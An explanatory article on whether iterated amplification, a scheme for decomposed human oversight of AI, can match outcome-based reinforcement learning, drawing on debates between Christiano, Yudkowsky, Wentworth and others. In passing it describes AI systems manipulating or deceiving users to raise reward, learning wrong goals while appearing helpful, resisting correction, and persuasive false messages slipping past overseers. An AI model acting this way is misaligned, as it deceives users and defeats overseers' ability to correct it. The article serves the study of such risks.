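# Decomposed human oversight and the capabilities learned by outcome-based reinforcement learning

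## Two ways to train an AI: amplified human judgement and reward for results

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to do work that no single person could check. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI answer those, the person combines the answers, and engineers train the AI to give the combined answer by itself. Then they repeat the process with the improved AI. Outcome-based reinforcement learning instead rewards a system for its final result, such as a won game or a correct answer, and lets it use any strategy it finds. Researchers disagree about whether amplification must produce weaker systems than outcome-based reinforcement learning does. Amplification's value as a safety measure depends partly on how capable the resulting systems are, because developers compete with one another and many would pass over a safe method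 that gave them weaker systems.

### Rewards, policies and search

Every machine learning method needs a training signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) defines as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing in order to help it learn. For the board game Go, a short program can supply the signal by counting the score. For image recognition, a person can supply it by labelling pictures. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge what the AI did. For such tasks, developers often use a measurable substitute, such as users' satisfaction ratings in place of long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximizes the ratings may learn to manipulate the users. Researchers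 use the term reward hacking for earning high reward in a way the designers did not want.

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) takes actions and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Its value function gives the value of each situation, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from there onwards. In symbols, V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], where s is the situation, the r's are the later rewards and E is the average over everything that might happen under the current policy. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so the value of a position depends only on how likely the player is to win from it.

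Tree search is a way of looking ahead before acting. The program tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, building a branching tree of possible futures. Go has far too many continuations for any computer to try them all, so Monte Carlo tree search runs a fixed number of simulated continuations and uses most of them on the lines that have looked good so far.

Reinforcement learning is outcome-based when the reward depends on the final result and not on the steps that led there. Its opposite, process supervision, gives feedback on each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a clear case of outcome-based training, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against test cases, and nobody grades the reasoning. The program then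 subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each solution's reward and divides the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. The result is the solution's "advantage". If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the solutions with positive advantages, whatever reasoning they contain. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for setting its reasoning apart from its answer, but this reward doesn't affect the advantages once all 16 solutions do so.

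### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind published in 2017, reached superhuman strength without studying any human games. The program started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters. The network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, a number that estimates whether the player whose turn it is will win.

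The moves that p favours are only proposals. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. Q is the average of the network's evaluations in the part of the tree below that move. U is an exploration bonus, which is high for moves that the network rates as probable and that the search has seldom visited. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p did.

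The program uses π to pick moves for both players until the game ends. The rules of Go determine the winner. For every position in the game, the program stores the result as z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if not.

Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a single quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² shrinks as the network's estimate v gets closer to the real winner. The term −π · log p shrinks as the proposals p get closer to the search's improved probabilities π, and c‖θ‖² discourages large parameters. The network therefore learns to propose immediately the moves that it previously took 1,600 simulations to find. This is distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower, larger process. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches give the network better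 targets to match. As a safeguard, DeepMind used a new network to generate games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best network so far. The first full run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games.

### How iterated amplification works

Iterated amplification replaces the search with a person. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for a human expert H who works on a question with the help of several copies of the current model X. The overseer is the person who supplies the training signal, with or without such help.

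Paul Christiano has a small example of one round. It comes from Christiano (2019), *Capability amplification*, an essay he first posted in 2016. Someone asks which is more soluble in water, table salt or table sugar, and the model's own reply is "I don't know". The overseer puts three easier questions to copies of it:

- How do you quantify solubility in water? By measuring how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
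- How much table salt dissolves in a liter of water? 360 grams.
- How much sugar dissolves in a liter of water? 2 kilograms.

The overseer compares the two amounts and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt, an answer no copy of the model could have given directly. In the next step, called distillation, engineers train X on this question and answer, along with many other pairs made the same way, until X can answer such questions directly. In the following round, the overseer can treat a comparison of solubilities as a single step in a larger problem, such as how to separate a mixture of sugar and salt.

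At first X answers at random, so the overseer is effectively working alone. X learns to copy the simplest answers, which makes it slightly useful on questions one step harder, and the range of questions it can handle grows from there. The teamwork can be inefficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the team's answers are still worth learning from. To save the expert's time, they also train a second model to imitate how the expert chooses sub-questions and combines the replies.

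Training uses the sub-questions only to produce target answers, so the trained model, X, does not have to work through them. Christiano and colleagues expect that X may solve the task in a quite different way, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Distillation can use imitation, but it can also use reinforcement learning with rewards that come from the overseer's judgement. In that case, the overseer and the copies score X's answers, and X learns to maximize the score.

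In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in the role of the human. In one task, the model saw a rule σ that shuffles 64 items and had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. The algorithm halved the problem at each step, since applying σ ten times is the same as applying it five times and then five times more. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks almost as fast as with ordinary training on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The results show that the loop can be stable but, as the researchers acknowledge, leave open whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

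A more recent experiment tested a related scheme with real people, and the result is less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model divide safety-related questions into parts, answer the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to human raters. Groups of three raters got 64.5% of questions right with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. The comparison does not isolate the cause, and the scheme differs from amplification because the model splits the questions and nobody trains a new model on the answers. Still, amplification assumes that an overseer can get help from an AI without adopting its mistakes, and these raters often adopted them.

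### HCH, the limit of amplification

Christiano considers repeated amplification with perfect distillation, where each new model answers exactly as the overseer and the previous copies would have. If the first model returns nothing, one round of amplification gives the equivalent of a person working alone. A second gives a person who can ask questions of people working alone, and each further round adds a layer of people underneath. Under some simple assumptions, the process converges on a fixed point, which another round would leave unchanged.

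This limit closely resembles what Christiano (2018) calls HCH, a recursive abbreviation of the title *Humans Consulting HCH*. If a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it with the machine's help, he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano considers this the best way so far to state precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" would be.

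Nobody can build HCH, because amplification would reach it only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training, as Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. HCH also needs the people in it to act sensibly. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no one ever does any work, so he has to answer what he can and pass on only smaller questions. Christiano concedes that if the questions don't get smaller, more than one process fits the definition of HCH, and some of them may be bad. One reader gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

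Christiano guessed that a tree of people ten levels deep, in which each person had one day and could ask ten questions, might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, given some extra way to pass long messages. He added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree would take about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of one person's time, so the proposal relies on distillation to compress the work into a model that answers quickly.

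### Where the training signal comes from

Christiano claimed in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that the two loops have the same structure. They differ in how success is determined. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, regardless of anyone's opinion. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that this holds even when both players move at random, so the Go program receives some true information from its first game onwards. Amplification has no such rules for judging an answer. What counts as a good answer is, in the words of Christiano and colleagues, "only implicit in how a human decides to combine the answers to subquestions". For the transit system, that includes value judgements about which risks are acceptable and how to weigh one group of passengers against another.

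Amplification is meant for tasks where no outside referee can score the result, but the lack of a referee also raises doubts about the method. The case for its safety, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) puts it, is that whatever capability the stronger AI has "originates from human supervision". AlphaGo Zero can learn a strategy simply because it wins, even if nobody understands why, whereas a strategy enters an amplified model's training targets only if an overseer, with help, arrives at it or judges it to be good. But if the overseer is wrong, nothing inside the loop will correct the mistake, and distillation will teach it to the next model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, treats this as the fundamental difficulty for all such methods, whose designers need good reasons to believe that human oversight carries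 over correctly to situations that humans cannot directly understand.

### Three things that "falls short" can mean

People who say that amplification falls short of outcome-based reinforcement learning may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other two.

Amplification may never reach some capabilities, however long it runs. Christiano calls a policy C reachable from a policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper set such that no amplified policy from the lower set is as good as any policy in the upper one. In his artificial example, a person's brain contains an arbitrary rule that takes in a string of ones and zeros, one per second, and returns a one or a zero, and the only way to learn the result is to ask. If each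 round of amplification lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will reveal the result for a string of N + 1 digits. This doesn't matter if the rule is noise, but if it encodes how to make accurate predictions, a system without it may lose to one that has it. Hubinger names a less artificial candidate, flashes of intuition that a tree of people might be unable to reproduce.

Another claim is that amplification may be able to reach everything that reward for results reaches, but only with far more human effort, computation or time. Hubinger asks separately whether a proposal's final product is good enough ("performance competitiveness") and whether a team with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead ("training competitiveness"). Someone who thinks amplification requires too many resources can still accept that HCH would solve any problem. Amplification doubled the computation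 in the 2018 experiments, which is a small increase, but the researchers already knew how to split every question in those tasks.

The remaining claim is that amplification can keep up only by giving up some of its safety. One design Hubinger analyses trains a model to imitate the overseer and the copies, and also rewards it for how well a person performs in some environment with the help of its answers. The reward gives a richer signal and lets the model learn long tasks that imitation alone might not teach. It also trains the model to change what a person does, which could encourage it to trick that person. The limit of training is HCH if imitation dominates by the end, but if the reward dominates, the limit is whatever behaviour scores best in the environment, which is generally much harder to understand in advance. Christiano sees a similar tension in HCH, where a cautious person at the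 center makes the system weaker but more likely to serve what that person wants. He leaves open whether a prudent person could avoid this tradeoff.

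## The argument that decomposed oversight must fall short

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote the most detailed early critique of amplification. Christiano answered it point by point, and Yudkowsky published the replies alongside his own text. Researchers in reinforcement learning have since made a separate argument about the limits of human judges. This argument does not depend on how people divide up their work.

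### A group that understands what its members do not

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines agents that each work for at most one day and then stop for good. Each agent starts the day knowing only arithmetic but is bright enough to understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asks how any number of these agents could together invent Hessian-free optimization.

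Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training computes the gradient g, which gives the slope of the network's error with respect to each parameter. A better step would also allow for how those slopes change along the way. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that contains this information, and the step d that makes the best use of it solves the equation Hd = −g. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so the method never writes the table down. It only needs the product of H with some direction v, which it can estimate from two gradients:

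Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the current parameters and ε for a small number. A series of well-chosen directions gives a good approximation to d.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, although it was already out of fashion in 2018, because he wanted an example with no everyday metaphor. A person who has never studied calculus can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but no similar picture would let them use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, they would be very unlikely to think of it.

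Yudkowsky allows one way for the agents to succeed. Each could mechanically carry out one small step of a program that none of them understands. People can run any computer program this way, including a superhuman AI. He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole gives fluent replies. Searle used the example to argue that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks it can, and that the person inside therefore can't express their own taste in food when the room orders at a restaurant. In the same way, kind and honest people in what he calls a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" couldn't tell whether the whole was using Hessian-free optimization for good or for evil.

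This argument is mainly about safety. Even if a tree of people could reach any capability, according to the argument, beyond some point they would do so only by running something they can't steer. Amplification would then lose the advantage that justified using people.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system must be safe because its parts are. In his view, a system becomes dangerous because of specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well by some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful process of this kind, combine them into a more capable system without introducing one, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still set up a harmful search between them, which would put the project "back to square one". He thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive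 work", and suggested that they find simple tasks on which their predictions differed and run the experiment. Hessian-free optimization could not serve as the test, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

In the comments on the critique, Christiano answered the example more directly. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalize, because different people can hold different parts of a formal definition. On this view, intuition mostly saves time by letting people quickly reach conclusions they could reach slowly by following formal rules. This seems right for applying a method such as Hessian-free optimization, but it is less convincing for inventing one, because someone first has to think of the right definitions, and a blind search for them could take extremely long.

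Other commenters tried to work out how much time each person would need. Christiano asked one sceptic whether 100,000 scientists, working for a week each in succession, could match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic thought they probably could, although this takes about 1,900 times as much labour. But the same person doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even with more than 40,000 times as much labour. A newcomer with a week can absorb what the others have found and still have days left to add to it. Nobody can do that in ten minutes, so the knowledge has to be held in the way the group is organised, and its members become "human transistors". Another commenter worried that even a week might be too short for creative science, because a scientist might spend all of it catching up.

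Christiano answered worries about wasted labour by arguing that training runs only a few nodes of the tree at a time, so an inefficient tree mainly means more rounds of training. This reduces the wasted labour, but it doesn't help if people with short working lives can't do the task at all. In 2018, Christiano predicted that good demonstrations of people breaking up such tasks, without acting like transistors in a computer, would probably arrive within one or two years. Two years later, he agreed that they had not. He was content with the progress on easier problems, though it had been much slower than he hoped.

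### A loop with nothing outside it

Yudkowsky also criticizes the comparison with AlphaGo, whose training can use the rules of Go to measure success. He asks the reader to imagine a different Go program, a recurrent neural network that feeds its internal state back into itself and can run for any number of steps. Up to a point, its moves improve the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then trains it to predict, from there, the state after another 200, and so on.

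The result should be a stronger player only if the original network would keep improving when left to run. Yudkowsky stipulates that it would not. The network settles on one choice of best move, or keeps switching between several, and the training provides no outside signal of whether any of those choices is good. By analogy, amplification can produce no better conclusions than the original person would reach after unlimited thought.

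Yudkowsky said that he would trust a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos to do well, but he worried that the proposal has to use something much weaker. Training needs many examples of human work, which developers couldn't collect if each example took a month, so the people being imitated would get about a day. He also understood Christiano to be starting with agents less intelligent than an average person. Yudkowsky was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

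Christiano accepts the analogy and agrees that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he expects that even people who each have little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. The Go example doesn't settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky built the plateau into it as an assumption. It shows only that such a loop can stall without anyone noticing. Whether human deliberation stalls is a question about people, and the answer bears directly on whether some capabilities are beyond amplification's reach.

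### The price of imperfect copies

Yudkowsky expects the scheme to fail but finds one idea in it valuable. Developers can often check that a system does some task X, but they can't easily check that it does only X. For example, they could confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube without noticing that it also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have no properties that the person lacks.

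Imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky's example is Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI able to imitate people perfectly would therefore have to be more capable than they are, and its developers would need to make it safe before using it. If they settle for imperfect imitation, the guarantee weakens, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to think it weakens slowly.

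Christiano never planned to rely on perfect imitation. He wants a more capable overseer to examine how the model reached its answer, and separate techniques to find the situations in which the model would behave worst. He says both are hard problems, and that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if somebody convinced him that either was impossible. Christiano has also argued that later language models count against Yudkowsky's pessimism about imitation, because they copy people inexactly but still do useful work and usually have sensible views about what a person ought to do. This is evidence that an imperfect copy can be useful, but it is weaker evidence about how a large bureaucracy of copies would perform on a problem that none of them understands.

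Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed more about overhead than about anything else. They had discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and checking them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that this would multiply the computation by a million and might need 14 million samples, each requiring a day of someone's thinking. He would accept a slowdown of about 20 to 1. Christiano was stricter and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a project, but he had by then given up on large collections of predictors and preferred other techniques. Yudkowsky's figures are therefore a strong objection to that one design, but little evidence about the overhead of amplification in general.

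### Problems that do not factor

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more practical argument in 2022. To factor a problem is to split it into parts that different people can solve separately. Wentworth accepts that many problems factor well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argues that a plan to align AI this way has to factor every sub-problem that comes up, and that a single one people can't split without missing something crucial is enough to ruin the result. If a project needs 100 sub-problems to factor, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

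Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from ordinary work. Wentworth expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than an owner who knows what the contract should achieve working with a lawyer who knows the law. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve this problem. A commenter with a background in engineering described why design work is hard to divide. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realizes that the customer's real requirements are different. To notice such solutions, one person has to know about all of these areas.

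He also cites an experiment by Ought, an organization that studied how to break up reasoning. Participants worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles, each spending a few minutes on a puzzle and leaving notes in a shared document for the next person. According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, people mostly repeated one another's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

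Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had expected this. Before anyone played the game, he estimated that one puzzle would take at least 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take him alone, and so would need more than 1,500 people. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The failure is therefore good evidence that very short turns, with little chance to agree on a method, work badly, but it is weaker evidence about people who have a day or a week.

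Shah's main objection is that a company is a poor model for copies of one AI. The staff of a bureaucracy often don't share its goals. Each employee also has to learn a new method separately, whereas developers who teach a method to one model have taught it to every copy. And if each agent can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰, which may be able to use strategies that no company could. Wentworth accepted the point about shared methods and said that researchers should test it on people. He wasn't persuaded by the point about size, because real bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as the bureaucracies grow.

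Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, argued that copies of a single person might avoid most of the inefficiency of organizations, since economic theory traces most of it to people wanting different things. Wentworth answered that even people with the same aims have trouble finding out what matters to whom. A commenter gave an example from the pandemic, when the members of a shared house trusted one another but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. The negotiations ended when each person began paying the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Shared goals would therefore remove some of the difficulty of working together, but a tree of copies would still need an efficient way to pass on information about what matters to whom.

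Christiano's 2018 comments may be the best answer to the claim that one sub-problem can make the scheme fail. Some steps, such as a flash of creative insight, may well be impossible to split. The overseer could replace such a step with a search through many candidate ideas, provided that the work of checking a candidate can be split. A sub-problem then makes the scheme fail only if people can divide neither the sub-problem nor the work of checking proposed solutions. This makes Wentworth's condition much harder to meet, but brute-force search can take a great deal of computation, and a powerful search may find a bad proposal that passes the check.

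Wentworth has a related worry about safety. Someone deep in the tree may ignore the task and send back a message they think the person at the top urgently needs to hear. If the message is persuasive, others will pass it up whether or not it is true. A huge tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that spread best, even if everyone means well.

### A ceiling on judgement in advance

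The reinforcement learning argument would apply even if every problem could be split. It comes from David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, who argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an AI's action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that such rewards usually place an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the AI can't discover a better strategy if the rater doesn't appreciate it.

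To see how the ceiling works, suppose a rater gives a familiar treatment plan 8 points and an unfamiliar one 4, but in practice the familiar plan would deserve 6 and the unfamiliar one 9. An AI trained on the ratings will learn to propose the familiar plan. More training or a larger model will only make it do so more reliably, because the mistake is in the reward.

Silver and Sutton want what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, if they judge an action after its result. Someone who has eaten a cake and reports that it was tasty is describing a consequence, while an expert who approves of the recipe is predicting one.

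Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with the checking software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, draws a similar lesson from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

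The ceiling argument is strong if the judge never improves, but amplification tries to improve the judge. An overseer with a thousand AI assistants might work out why the unfamiliar plan is better and raise its score, and after another round of training might recognize even better plans. Silver and Sutton don't discuss this possibility. To show that the ceiling would eventually stop rising, they would also have to argue that some strategies can't be justified in advance by any amount of organized thought, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Wentworth claim.

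Silver and Sutton also warn that an AI without grounding will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. An AI trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it. This is a serious objection to training on human opinion alone, but a weaker one to amplification, because an overseer can ask for experiments and read the results. Christiano wrote in the 2018 comments that he never expected amplification to produce facts about the world by thought alone, and that he wanted it to find a good way to handle new evidence.

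The argument that decomposed oversight takes more work than learning from outcomes is stronger, at least where results are quick and easy to measure. Checking a proof or scoring a finished game takes almost no work, while a tree of people and AI copies might need an enormous amount to predict the result. Where results are slow, outcome-based learning can lose this advantage. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however well an AI designs it, and suggest that such delays might naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

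Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an AI acts alone for long periods, and that an AI that no longer thinks in human ways may be harder to interpret. They propose a reward that users can adjust. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network combines heart rate, sleep and step counts into a score, and changes the combination when the user is dissatisfied. They think this could correct many bad goals early, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but they offer no guarantee. Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agrees that powerful future AI will learn in roughly the way they describe, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make it care about people or follow their commands. An AI whose reward depends on a user's satisfaction could also raise its score by deceiving or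 pressuring the user.

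## The argument that amplification can match reinforcement learning

Christiano's case for amplification starts from a system that a safe AI would have to match. In March 2018 he described an AI that combines known methods and could plausibly outcompete people if its networks were very powerful. He also argued that this AI would be unsafe. He uses it as a benchmark because the further a safe design falls behind it, the more tempted developers will be to abandon safety.

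### The system that a safe AI has to match

Developers train three parts of the benchmark at the same time. The first is a generative model, which predicts what will happen next from everything the AI has done and observed so far. Training raises the probability it gives to what really happened. The second is a reward function, a network that learns to predict human scores. People score possible sequences of actions, along with the observations that the generative model predicts. Developers show people the sequences that the system rates highest, since those are the ones it might carry out.

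The remaining parts are a policy and a value function, which learn in roughly the same way as AlphaGo Zero's. In Go, the rules determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. The benchmark instead uses the generative model to predict the likely consequences of an action and the reward function to evaluate them. A tree search looks for sequences of actions with high predicted scores. The policy learns to propose the action that the search found best, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate.

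Christiano expected two problems. The system searches for observations that look good to people, but the actual state of the world may not be good. The networks may also learn the wrong goals, because many goals lead to high scores in training. A network with a wrong goal could pursue it in new situations and appear helpful for as long as that served the goal.

The safe version makes three changes. The scores come from an overseer helped by AI copies instead of from unaided people. Amplification supplements or replaces the generative model, so that the overseer can find out whatever the model's predictions imply. Finally, developers check the trained system for bad behavior. They can search for situations where it misbehaves and train it on them, try to prove limits on what it will do, or examine its internal workings.

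The first change still uses reinforcement learning but takes the reward from the amplified overseer's judgement. To score actions reliably, the overseer has to be more capable than the system in training. Copies of each trained system help the overseer remain more capable than the next one.

For the result to compete with the benchmark, Christiano needs three conditions to hold:

- People with enough time to think can make good enough decisions to outcompete an unaligned AI in the long run.
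- Amplification can match the sophistication of the benchmark's policy, value function and generative model.
- The checks for bad behavior don't cost too much or prevent the AI from learning complex models.

Yudkowsky's worry that human deliberation might stall concerns the first condition. The third depends on engineering techniques that other approaches to safety also need. Most of the disagreement about capabilities is about the second condition, which is specific to amplification. A policy that learns from rewards can absorb patterns that nobody has put into words, and amplification has to match its performance using questions and answers, without much overhead.

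Christiano listed all this as research still to do. He hadn't yet defined the bad behavior that the checks should rule out, though his leading candidate was incorrigibility, which roughly means resisting correction.

### Creative insight and search

Wei Dai challenged Christiano on the second condition by asking how amplification could split up a mental process that the overseer can't see. Reinforcement learning will presumably match people at some point, including on problems that people solve by creative insight. To compete, the person in an amplified system has to break such problems down, but people can't observe the mental procedures that produce their own ideas. A mathematician may be able to check a new idea in minutes without being able to give a useful account of how to come up with one.

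Christiano replied that the overseer doesn't need to see it. He argued that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, so can amplification that starts from a small set of basic abilities. The overseer can search through possible ideas during the amplification step, which makes amplification "structurally identical" to reinforcement learning.

Dai didn't understand how this could work, because the number of possible ideas grows exponentially with their length, and searching through all of them would be too slow. Christiano answered that AlphaZero faces the same problem and gets around it by distillation, training a network on the results of one small search so that the next search can look further ahead.

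Suppose a puzzle requires 40 yes-or-no choices, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In the first round, the overseer's copies work only on puzzles with ten choices left and try all 1,024 combinations. Distillation then trains the model to recognize at once whether such a puzzle has a solution. In the second round, the copies solve puzzles with 20 choices left by trying all 1,024 combinations of ten choices and using the model to check whether the remaining ten can be solved. Two more rounds extend the method to 40 choices, and no single search has more than 1,024 branches.

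The saving depends on distillation, in which the model has to find a pattern that lets it skip the search. For some puzzles, such as guessing a random password, no such pattern exists. But a reinforcement learner would fail at those too, and Christiano accepted that amplification would fail wherever reinforcement learning does. Dai still doubted that the overseer could always apply what the model had learned on short problems to longer ones, because nobody can read the learned heuristics.

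The reply convincingly answers Dai's question. Creative people can't explain their methods, but evolution and learning produced those methods without needing an explanation, and a search inside amplification could do the same. The reply doesn't show that *safe* amplification can be creative. Christiano called the equivalence clear "if you don't care about alignment" and said the difficult problem was to run the search without introducing malign optimization, a process that works towards harmful ends.

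The safety of this search depends on how the 1,024 candidates are scored. If a measured result scores them, the search can find anything that reinforcement learning could find, including strategies that get the result by harmful means, and the overseer adds no protection. If the overseer scores them, a harmful strategy has to get past the overseer's judgement, but so does a good strategy that looks strange. The system is then still a reinforcement learner, but it learns from the overseer's judgements instead of outcomes. Christiano's argument therefore makes it hard to claim that amplification can never reach creative abilities, but it leaves open whether amplification can reach them and keep its safety advantage.

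Dai also asked what amplification was supposed to match. A capable reinforcement learner could learn to run any other kind of AI inside its own network, so competing with everything it might do would mean competing with every possible AI. Christiano's goal is narrower. He wants a safe version of the optimization that the learning algorithm performs, and he leaves aside whatever the trained agent later decides to do, such as build another AI. He treats a problem as separate if a secure and trustworthy human would face it too.

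Dai wasn't satisfied, because there is no clear line between thinking that an agent has learned and another AI technique that it runs. He added that developers could use a less cautious form of amplification, in which people work on large pieces of a task and contribute all their intuition and expertise. He thought amplification could be either safe or state of the art, depending on how finely it divided the work, but not both. Christiano answered that learning from human experts raises a different problem, because the experts' abilities may be hard to separate from harmful behavior. Treating the two problems separately is a reasonable way to organize research, but it limits the claim. Even if Christiano is right, a developer with a safe counterpart to AlphaZero could still lose to a competitor who used some other method.

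### What the comparison with Go leaves out

The claim of structural identity rests on the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, but the LessWrong user fig, in *fig's shortform*, questions whether Christiano describes that program correctly. Fig objects to his statement that AlphaGo Zero uses a "rollout" to see who wins. In computer Go, a rollout is a fast game played to the end to evaluate a position. An earlier version, AlphaGo Fan, used rollouts in its search, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't. Christiano's wording also suggests that the networks first learned from examples and that the search came later, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

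These corrections seem right, but they weaken the argument only slightly, because the comparison with amplification depends only on the search inside AlphaGo Zero's training loop. AlphaGo Fan used search only when playing, after training.

*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (Alex Mennen, 2018) raised a more important problem. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification.) People measure a Go program by how often it wins, which doesn't separate what the program can do from what it is trying to do. A weak program that tries to win is well aligned but not very capable. A program whose value network rated positions more or less arbitrarily could be highly capable but badly aligned, because tree search would make it very good at reaching highly rated positions, whether or not they won games.

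Something like this can happen to AlphaGo Zero on a small scale. If the network overrates a bad position, the search will favour moves that lead to it. But the search also evaluates the positions that follow, and the network's lower ratings of those help correct the mistake. Mennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment. Distillation makes both a little worse, since the network only approximates the search. The program gets stronger overall because each search gains more than the previous distillation lost.

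Mennen thinks amplification should aim for the same balance. Distillation may never be perfect, but that's acceptable if the next round of amplification can correct its errors. This standard is more realistic than perfect copying, and it answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect imitation. But it relies heavily on the overseer. The results of finished Go games eventually show that a position was overrated, whereas in amplification the overseer has to notice that the model has learned a wrong value. If the model has learned more than the overseer knows, it may contain mistakes that the overseer can't detect.

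Christiano accepted much of this. He wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep an AI aligned, but that letting a well-meaning policy think for longer might keep it aligned. In the comments, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

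### Ascription universality

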